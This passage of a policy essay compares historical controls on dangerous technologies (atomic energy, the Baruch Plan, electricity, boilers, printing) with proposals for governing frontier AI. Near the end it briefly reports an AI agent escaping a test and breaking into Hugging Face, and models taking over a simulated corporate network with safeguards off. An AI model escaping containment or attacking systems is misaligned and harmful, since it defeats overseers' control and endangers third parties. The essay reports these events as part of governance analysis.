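Meanwhile, some of the most useful information was on sale. In August 1945 the government had published the Smyth Report, an account of the Manhattan Project, partly to show the public which information was open and which was secret. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

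### Private reactors

By 1954 both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs, so American secrecy protected less, and firms wanted to sell reactors at home and abroad. The U.S. Congress now provided for construction permits, hearings and court review, which made atomic power look more like an ordinary licensed industry.

The government still carried much of the risk. Insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress promised another $500 million and capped the industry's liability at the total. Compulsory public ownership of reactor fuel ended in 1964. An amendment of that year, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, refers to material "whether owned by the Government or others".

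### Why inspection looked too weak

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate over its control. Churchill had favoured international control of air power between the wars, according to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, but he thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". After Hiroshima the idea became respectable. In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the consultants. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied most of the technical ideas.

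The result was what people usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered the obvious plan, in which countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. They rejected it unanimously, mainly for these reasons:

- Peaceful and military work are the same for much of the way. An inspector at a plutonium reactor would have to guess what its owners meant to do with the plutonium.
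- One large enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would also have to keep track of individual scientists, and probably students.
- People who only inspected would fall behind the science, and they could not look for a secret factory if they had never heard of the process it used.
- Few good scientists would want a dreary job hunting for evidence of bad faith.
- Foreigners questioning people in every mine and factory would cause constant friction. Countries that suspected each other of cheating would also have a reason to cheat first.

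The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and it alone would study atomic explosives. A national uranium mine would then be illegal whatever its owners planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would only have to find it. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". Because the Authority would also do research, its staff would know the latest methods and have more interesting work.

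The plan relied on controlling uranium, because no other natural substance can sustain a chain reaction and rich deposits were known in only a few places. Countries and private firms could still use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and build some power stations. The consultants estimated that about half of any large atomic power industry would have to belong to the Authority.

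They also planned for the system's collapse. The Authority's plants would be spread among countries, so that if governments seized the plants on their territory, none would get far ahead. Spreading them out was a better answer to the danger of seizure than a promise not to seize them, though it meant putting bomb materials within reach of several governments that did not yet have any. The interwar plans for international aviation had faced the same danger.

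The power stations depended on "denatured" fuel, which would be useless for bombs until someone purified it. The consultants thought that anyone who diverted the fuel from one station would need two or three years to make a few weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe call this hope misguided, which seems right about plutonium but too harsh about uranium. Most power stations today use uranium that is too dilute for a bomb, and enriching it further takes a special plant. But modern centrifuge plants are far smaller and easier to hide than the enormous enrichment plants of 1946, a change the consultants had warned might happen.

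### What Baruch added

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made several changes to the plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

The consultants had said little about how to respond to signs of a violation. An article from Los Alamos National Laboratory describes their plan as relying more on openness and cooperation than on punishment. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the veto on atomic matters, so that none of the Security Council's five permanent members could protect itself or an ally from punishment. His plan left more of the mining and refining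 to private companies, under the Authority's supervision.

Baruch was right that a rule needs a penalty, but he probably spent too much effort on the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power started building bombs, the only real sanction would be war, and other countries could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Abolishing the veto would have mattered more if a small country had cheated with a great power's protection. Even then, giving up the veto was a lot to ask of the Soviet Union, which the United States and its allies could easily outvote.

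The order of the steps was a bigger problem. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to give up both at once. The United States could then have withdrawn having lost very little.

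### The Soviet reply and the end of the talks

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require all existing bombs to be destroyed within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. The veto would stay, and a committee would work out how to check compliance. Each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. The Soviet proposal reversed the order of the American plan, so the United States would disarm before anyone knew whether the checks worked.

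In December 1946 the UN commission voted ten to none to approve a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a refusal. Talks continued until 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August of that year.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks faced too many obstacles for better diplomacy to have saved them. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed bombing targets to the US air force, so the Soviet Union had a real security reason to refuse them. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

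Many American officials saw little need for a deal because they expected to stay ahead for years. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two senior scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up in about four. Secrecy rules made it hard to challenge Groves's forecast, which depended partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. By his count, this effort controlled 97 per cent of world output in December 1945. But the Soviet Union found enough ore on its own territory and in Eastern Europe. Control over a supply can look much more complete than it is if nobody has yet had a strong reason to look for other sources.

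### Nine lessons from 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study to help people who may have to govern other powerful technologies, including AI. They draw nine main lessons, which come down to roughly this:

- A frightening new technology can turn a radical plan into official policy. Shortly before 1946, hardly any government would have discussed giving an industry to the UN.
- Supporters have different motives and change their minds. Sceptics and cynics can be essential allies, but they are often the first to leave.
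- Secrecy strengthens the people who control the information, and it leads to bad decisions.
- Public opinion matters but is often confused. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.
- Technical experts can shape a plan, but they need political skill. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after one meeting and kept him away from policy.
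- Governments muddle through, and domestic quarrels affect what they offer abroad.
- A workable agreement is hard to reach, and even trying for one carries risks.

They also find that violent solutions gained support. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening it with war. A state that is about to lose its monopoly can be tempted to use force, a danger of state ownership that Lilienthal's group did not discuss.

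The advice about secrecy and experts seems sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that a better process would not have produced a deal. If so, following the advice in 1946 would only have helped the government better understand a negotiation that was going to fail anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe partly answer this by treating the episode as a single case that could have gone differently, and by drawing their lessons more from how people behaved than from the outcome. That is reasonable, but they had far fewer sources on Moscow than on Washington, so the lessons are better evidence about Washington.

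### Inspection after all

Governments eventually adopted something close to the plan the consultants had rejected. A post on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a much weaker body that carried out "partial measures". The agency owns no mines or power stations. Its inspectors check records, measure materials and install cameras at plants owned by states and companies.

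The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made these inspections compulsory for most of the world. It allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons, but commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

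*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, though many critics dispute the comparison. One argument in the review is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed because by then the two superpowers could destroy each other, so both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but the treaty also required far less of them, since neither had to give up any bombs to join.

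Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five recognized as nuclear powers by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. This is far fewer than people once expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be fifteen to twenty-five within about a decade. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

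Some of what the consultants feared did happen. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and they learned how large it was only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1992, inspectors did find discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006.

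Lilienthal's group was right that inspectors could miss a hidden programme, but too pessimistic in saying that a system based on inspection offered no prospect of security. Alliances also discouraged countries from building bombs. Many that could have built them had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and both superpowers put pressure on their friends, so it's hard to say how much the inspectors achieved by themselves. The inspectors also had the easier task of checking countries that had mostly decided not to build bombs, whereas the 1946 plan was meant to restrain the great powers.

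### Did Britain nationalise electricity because it was dangerous?

While Congress was setting up its atomic monopoly, Britain was preparing to nationalise electricity, which had been killing people and starting fires for decades. A 1947 Act transferred more than 500 suppliers to public boards from April 1948. This would be a second case of a state taking over a technology to make it safe only if danger had been the reason.

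Danger seems to have played almost no part in the nationalisation of Britain's electricity supply. Labour promised in its 1945 manifesto that public ownership would lower charges and prevent wasteful competition. Britain's many small suppliers had long produced more expensive power than large American stations, and private firms had little incentive to build the lines needed to connect them. Parliament had therefore created a public corporation, the Central Electricity Board, in 1926 to build a national grid. The Board bought power from the most efficient stations first, and within nine years Britain had caught up with the best American practice. Local councils already owned most of the suppliers in 1947, so nationalisation was partly a transfer from one public body to another.

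Other measures had dealt with the danger much earlier. In 1882 a society of British engineers drew up rules to prevent fires from electric lighting, and these rules became the basis of the national wiring code. New York's fire insurers had published similar rules the year before, and American insurers charged less for buildings that followed such rules. After overhead wires killed several people in New York in the late 1880s, the city forced companies to bury their wires but left the companies in private hands. When Britain began selling its electricity industry in 1990, the safety rules applied to the new owners too.

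The case for public ownership was much stronger for plutonium than for electricity. Faulty wiring kills one person or burns one building at a time, and an inspector can usually see what is wrong with it. Rules and insurance suit that kind of danger. A few kilograms of plutonium can destroy a city, so a government can't wait to learn from the first accident.

### What public ownership gained and what it cost

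No private American has ever built an atomic bomb. State ownership is part of the reason, because it kept dangerous material in a few places and let the Commission decide who could borrow it. But in 1946 hardly anyone outside government could have afforded a bomb factory anyway. Firms have been able to own the material under licence since 1964, and there have still been no private bombs. Strict licensing may have worked almost as well as ownership, at least once officials had nearly two decades of experience tracking the material.

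Legal ownership of nuclear material also did less to help the government keep track of it than accurate measurement would have. In 1965 the Commission found that roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs, was missing from a private plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, which processed government material. Some investigators suspected that it had gone to Israel, but nobody has ever proved whether someone stole it or the plant lost it in its pipes and waste.

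The Commission also had to develop atomic energy and protect people from it, and it set the safety standards for its own plants. In December 1949 staff at its plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet plants. People living downwind found out in 1986. In Britain, after a state-owned reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full report of the inquiry from the public. A government that owns a plant does not need to protect profits, but it may want to protect a weapons programme or its own reputation, and it can make embarrassing facts secret by law.

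This conflict continued under private ownership. After 1954 the Commission licensed private reactors while encouraging firms to build more of them, much as the Stationers had policed a trade they profited from. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could have separated safety regulation from the Commission's other work in 1946 while keeping public ownership, for example by letting an independent body inspect the government's plants.

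The largest harm, the nuclear buildup, is harder to blame on state ownership alone. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the number of atomic and hydrogen bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, all owned by the government. Private ownership of bombs would hardly have made the world safer, and Washington would have armed against the Soviet threat under almost any domestic law. But the Act of 1946, which was designed to keep bombs away from everyone except the government, set no limit on how many the government could build, and presidents approved more every year.

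## How much can historical cases prove?

Historical cases prove very little when people pick the ones that suit their argument, even if they get the facts right. Someone who wants strict rules for a new technology can cite the American boiler law of 1852, after which passengers were much less likely to die in explosions. An opponent can cite the licensing of the English press, which benefited London booksellers more than it did public order.

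### Alarm at every new machine

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, opens *History's message about regulating AI*, published by Brookings, with examples of past fears about new technologies. A sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon told his parishioners, "We must root out printing or printing will root us out". An Ohio school board called the steam railway a device of Satan, and others expected passing trains to stop hens from laying. Clergy in Baltimore preached so fiercely against the telegraph that Samuel Morse's assistant suggested suspending the first trial, in case of riots.

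Later alarms were often about children. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and judged more than half severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. People had similar worries about novels in the eighteenth century, and later about television and social media. Smiley (2022) writes that such fears rarely come true, but the studies in that paper are about why people distrust technology, not how often they are right.

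The case against early control can hold even if some alarms are reasonable. People tend to raise the alarm when they know least about a technology, and some of them stand to lose money from it. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe who complained to the Doge of Venice about printers in the early 1470s. He said their cheap books were teaching young girls sinfulness from Ovid, but his monastery also earned a good deal from copying manuscripts by hand. The Doge ignored him, but if he had banned the press, Venetians would have had little idea what they were missing.

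The harm done by more recent controls is easier to estimate. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but ethical objections delayed the trials until several vaccines had already been approved.

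Wheeler says history supports Elon Musk's call for oversight of AI, and he sums up its message as "Don't panic and don't stand still". He wants rules to address a technology's effects, and says governments did this with railways by regulating rates and worker safety, not tracks and switches. But governments also regulated equipment directly. Congress ordered American railways to fit air brakes and automatic couplers in 1893, and the boiler inspectors of 1852 tested the boilers themselves. Orben also wants better policy, and complains that each new panic delays useful measures by making researchers start from scratch.

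Past alarms about technology are also weaker evidence about some dangers than others. Most of Orben's examples concern what children read, heard or watched, so they provide little evidence about machines that can explode. And opponents of a technology can be right even when they fail to stop it. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The machines stayed, but the Luddites had been right that the machines threatened their livelihoods, and wages stagnated for decades while profits rose.

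### Warnings that came true and weapons nobody built

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee. The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, replies that many of the warnings people now laugh at were correct, including those of rulers who feared that coffee houses would breed revolution. The post also says that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. That claim is too strong, but the post is right that people often call a warning absurd without checking what happened.

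In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which someone had accused a government of regulating a health or environmental danger that did not exist. They counted a case as a false alarm only if the government had actually regulated and scientists later had high confidence that the suspected risk was not real. Four cases met both conditions: a mass vaccination against swine flu, warning labels on saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra maize planting to make up for a crop disease that did not return. The danger was real in about a third of the 88 cases, and scientists had not settled the question in another third.

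Hansen and Tickner's count doesn't establish their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. If every undecided case turned out harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than thirty. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the study's criteria could label non-existent risks as real, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious estimate as the true value. Still, the study gives good reason to distrust lists of famous false alarms.

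Governments have also given up technologies they had strong reasons to want. They have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

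Governments' decisions not to build a weapon are easy to overlook, so restraint may be more common than it seems. A rejected weapon may leave only a memo in a closed archive, without the factories and budgets that a finished weapon leaves behind. Historians who find the memo may assume that the weapon would never have worked, even if its designers were confident that it would.

Some of the best-known examples of restraint are weaker than they look. Lists of them sometimes include a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, where villages were full of guns. AI Impacts also questions whether the actors in its own cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials) gave up much by holding back. Cooling the planet by geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no single company or government would collect most of that, so forgoing it takes little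 self-control.

Restraint can also be a mistake, as the delay to challenge trials suggests. If societies often restrain the wrong things, people who think alarms are usually excessive and people who think restraint is common could both be right.

### How the choice of cases changes the answer

Selection bias arises when the cases studied are not representative of all the cases there were. Geddes (1990) gives a clear example in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries grew quickly often studied five that had: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over workers, so many scholars concluded that controlling labour helps an economy grow.

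Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free, to 4, where they were illegal, wholly controlled or facing severe violence. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, labour control accounted statistically for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample it accounted for 7 per cent, and countries with more control grew slightly more slowly. Governments in slow-growing countries had repressed workers just as often, but researchers had overlooked those countries.

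A study of only successful safety laws could go wrong in the same way. The boiler law of 1838 followed a terrible explosion and had no measurable effect. Someone who looked only at the successful law of 1852, which followed a series of terrible explosions, might conclude that disasters produce good regulation.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists cases in which someone seemed to have a large incentive to pursue a technology but didn't. The list can show that restraint happens, but not how often, because it leaves out technologies that people did pursue. A list of foolish alarms has the same limitation. Missing records add another bias, and its direction is hard to tell. Historians may miss weapons that governments quietly rejected, but they may also miss false alarms about products that soon disappeared.

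Researchers can reduce selection bias by choosing cases according to a rule. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) compared such rules in computer simulations and found that some lead to valid conclusions about causes much more reliably than others. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on this bias in case studies, argues that even researchers who do not want to generalise should worry about it.

### Hindsight and wrong dates

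In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918-19. One of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and according to Hansen and Tickner, the programme led to some deaths.

Officials knew that the flu of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and had spread widely before most of the vaccine was used, so their decision was less foolish than it looks now. It is fairer to ask whether they had a better option at the time. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought it would then take too long to distribute, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Failing to discuss it would have been a mistake even if the epidemic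 had come.

Hindsight can also make a successful precaution look unnecessary. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and prevent botulism, can form cancer-causing substances in the body. American officials made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C, which blocks the reaction, and the average amount left in cured meat eventually fell by four-fifths. Critics later called this one of the great unfounded health scares, but the danger may look small today partly because people acted on the warning.

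People also assume that a danger is imaginary because it did not arrive when predicted. Wheeler's 2019 Brookings essay describes Victorian fears that a machine would replace human reason as overwrought, since Charles Babbage never finished his computer. It then plays down fears about human-like AI because research was not moving at the feared pace. AI has advanced far faster since then, but the argument was weak even in 2019. Slow progress suggests that a danger is distant but doesn't show that it is imaginary. In 1780 anyone could have dismissed Lana's warning about airships on the same grounds.

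People who issue warnings can abuse this point too, because a prediction with no date can never be proved wrong. A warning is more useful if it specifies what would have to happen before the danger became real. Lana's bombers, for example, needed an airship that could be steered, so a government could have waited for one before worrying much about its cities.

### Analogies that suit the argument

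People compare AI with printing, electricity, steam power and the atomic bomb, and each comparison suggests a different policy. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of such metaphors, describes five stages, starting with innovation, at which a metaphor can influence what happens to a technology. An advocate can easily choose a policy first and then look for a historical case that supports it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the histories of the tobacco and oil industries, whose companies misled the public about the harm they were doing. It concludes that early action and transparency are important. It also includes the fair caveat that AI companies need not have the same motives, but readers who have just learned about tobacco companies will probably still expect concealment. If they had read instead about airlines, which gain from sharing what they learn from crashes,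 they might have expected more cooperation.

One remedy is to make the comparison more specific. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, separate the effects that follow from how a technology works from those that depend on people's choices. Identical copies follow from how a printing press works. The split in the Catholic Church also depended on translators and on princes willing to protect the reformers. By this standard, the vicar of Croydon was partly right. Printing helped drive his Church out of power in England, but presses in Spain did not have that effect.

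Officials will use analogies whatever scholars say, so it also helps if they consider a wide range and recognise that each one commits them to a claim about cause and effect. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* attributes this advice to Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who studied how officials use history.

### What 43 studies found in nuclear history

Hatz's survey of works that use nuclear history to think about AI is the fullest review of one such analogy. She searched academic databases and the web for studies and reports in English, and followed up their references. She included only works that focus on AI risks or governance, engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. The 43 works cover four subjects: the early development of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

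Critics often reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons because a bomb is a single kind of weapon, whereas AI is software with many uses, much of it privately controlled. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, which some authors have adapted to describe states threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. It also shows what can fail, and it makes radical proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously.

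This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it has two weaknesses. The search left out works that made no recommendations, so it probably excluded some scholars who had concluded that there is little to learn from the history. The review can therefore show how people use the analogy, but not how often experts find it useful. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when differences between the two technologies mean that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. If similarities and differences both support the analogy, hardly anything could count against it.

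Even this well-documented history leaves room for disagreement. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret. One study in the review finds that he had limited or ambiguous success, while another notes that spies later got through much stricter wartime security. Hatz acknowledges the underlying problem that the atomic bomb was invented only once and nobody can rerun the 1940s with a different policy.

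### The same five technologies, coded

Conclusions drawn from a few cases are fragile, as flight, printing, firearms, boilers and atomic energy can show. The table lists one important control for each. The delay is the time between an early warning and a clear case of harm. A control counts as anticipatory if it came before the particular harm it was meant to prevent, and as reactive if it came after. The atomic monopoly of 1946 came after Hiroshima but counts as anticipatory, because it was meant to keep bombs out of private hands and no private person had yet built one.

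| Technology | Time from warning to harm | Control | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 179 years, from Lana's book to the bombing of Venice in 1849 | Ban on bombing from the air, 1899 | Anticipatory | Failed |
| Printing | None, since de Strata complained about books already on sale | English licensing, 1559-1695 | Reactive | Mostly failed |
| Firearms | At most 67 years, from the emperor's decree to the murder of William of Orange in 1584 | Ban on wheel-locks, 1517 | Anticipatory | Failed |
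| Boilers | None, since an explosion in 1816 came before the advice of 1817 | Inspection and licences, 1852 | Reactive | Worked |
| Atomic energy | About 6 years, from physicists' warnings in 1939 to Hiroshima | State monopoly, 1946 | Anticipatory | Worked against private bombs |

Control worked for boilers and atomic energy, where the harm came before the warning or soon after it, and failed for flight and firearms, where the harm came decades later. These four cases are only weak evidence that governments control dangers well only when the dangers are close. If two successes fell among four cases by chance, they would land on the two shortest delays one time in six. Printing, which had no delay, also doesn't fit the pattern.

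The comparison between early and late control is even less stable:

| Case left out | Anticipatory controls that worked | Reactive controls that worked | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | Waiting is slightly better |
| Flight | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Timing makes no difference |
| Printing | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | Wait for the accident |
| Firearms | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Timing makes no difference |
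| Boilers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | Act early |
| Atomic energy | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Acting early never works |

How the cases are coded matters as much as which cases are chosen. The ban of 1899 counts as anticipatory because it was aimed at future airships, but someone who gives more weight to the balloons over Venice could call it reactive. The largely anticipatory safety rules of 1919, which probably helped make airliners safe, could represent flight instead. Japan's controls, which came after a century of war and were followed by two centuries of peace, could represent firearms. With those two changes, four of the five controls would count as successes instead of two, including both anticipatory ones. But the control of atomic energy would count as a failure if its aim was to limit the number of bombs in the world.

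### What five cases are good for

One good case is enough to refute a claim that something can't be done. The boiler law shows that a government can inspect a dangerous machine in private hands and save lives, even when some owners and engineers resist.

A case can also show how a control works or fails, because it contains many smaller pieces of evidence. The boiler record covers hundreds of explosions over several decades, and the sharpest improvement came when inspections began. The Commons' 1695 list of complaints details how press licensing went wrong. This evidence doesn't depend on how many other technologies there are, although the same mechanism may not operate elsewhere.

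We can learn very little from five cases about how often control succeeds. Even if they had been chosen at random and two had succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 5 to 85 per cent. These five are also famous partly because they did serious harm, so we can't use them to test the claim that most alarms are false. For a better test, researchers could list every danger raised in, say, the parliamentary debates of 1900, before looking at any outcomes, and then trace what happened with each one.

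## What do the precedents suggest for licensing, owning or banning advanced AI?

Past cases can help a government find the weak points in a particular plan, but there are too few of them to show how often control succeeds. As of early December 2026, American politicians have proposed licensing frontier AI, banning the most powerful kinds and giving the public half of the companies that make it. Britain wants an international agreement to keep frontier AI under human control.

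### Which older technology does AI resemble?

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He finds that AI resembles all of them in part, so the best model depends on what AI turns out to be like. He considers three possibilities:

- AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that officials can monitor. Nuclear governance would then be a useful model, perhaps with an international agency that lets other countries share the benefits without building their own systems.
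- AI poses little risk to safety. Governments could then leave most decisions to companies and engineers who agree on technical standards, as they did with the internet.
- AI is dangerous but cheap to develop. Vermeer would then look to genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies turned researchers' shared worries into guidelines.

He warns against copying American controls on encryption if AI is dangerous but cheap. Officials restricted exports of encryption products but could not stop people from sharing the algorithms and software, and the controls created a conflict between national security and the interests of American firms.

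These conditions are helpful, but a single AI model can meet different ones at different times. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but the result is a set of files that anyone who obtains them can copy. The model fits the nuclear case until someone steals or publishes it, and the cheap and dangerous case afterwards. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already citing them, so his comparison has some of the selection bias that affects other lists of precedents.

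In 2024 Vermeer thought there was too little agreement about the danger for a pause to work. An open letter had called for one in March 2023, but even many of its signatories ignored it. He thought an alarming incident might bring more agreement, and it partly has. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. But in September President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

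### Danger, speed and copying

The incident that most alarmed Congress took place that summer. OpenAI, a leading AI company, disclosed that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rep. Lieu's office identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Newer models are much better at attacking computer networks. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. So the test is strong evidence that the models can attack networks, but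 weaker evidence about how often they would succeed against a company that was defending itself.

| Technology and date of the rules | Harm before the rules | Speed of change | Ease of copying | Main owners | Control point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons, 1784 | Hardly any | Fast at first, then slow | Easy | Private people | None |
| Wheel-lock guns, 1517 | An accident and fear of crime | Slow | Hard without a skilled smith | Private people | Gunsmiths, but in many cities |
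| English printing, 1586 | Pamphlets had stirred up rebels | Slow | Easy for anyone with a press | Private printers | Type founders |
| Steamboat boilers, 1852 | At least 2,500 deaths | Gradual | Hard | Private firms | Boats, which had to stop at landings |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Two cities destroyed | Fast | Very hard | The US government | Uranium and the plants that process it |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Break-ins by AI agents, but no known catastrophe | Very fast | Easy once someone has the files | Private companies | Advanced chips |

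AI combines difficulties that earlier regulators mostly faced separately. It is privately owned, as steamboats were, and easy to copy, as pamphlets were. It is also changing faster than boilers or presses did. Regulators' main advantage is that training and running the largest models takes many advanced chips, which few companies can make.

The United States already uses this control point. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's chips in other countries without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that one of these developers, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to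 a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

Officials can count chips more easily than pamphlets, but they can still lose track of them. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major customer of Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Members of both parties are now pressing for stricter export controls in the annual defence bill.

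Uranium is the closest precedent for controlling chips, and it suggests some caution, because the Soviet Union found its own supply once it had a strong reason to look. Restricting chips gives China a similar reason to make better ones. Chip controls are also more useful for slowing the development of new models than for containing existing ones, because running a copy of a model takes far less hardware than training the original.

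### What politicians have proposed

| Proposal | Main measure | Closest precedent | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Boiler certificates, 1852 | Senator Schiff announced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Boiler inspectors, 1852 | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside assessments, without binding federal safety standards | Private boiler inspection in Britain | Before Congress |
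| AI Kill Switch Act | Power to order a shutdown | The safety valve out of the crew's reach, 1852 | In a House committee since July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition of the most powerful AI | The Hague ban on bombing from the air, 1899 | Introduced in September |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Public ownership of half of the largest AI companies | British electricity, 1947 | Introduced in June |
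| Manchester Compact | International principles on human control | The aviation convention of 1919 | Britain plans to seek it in 2027 |

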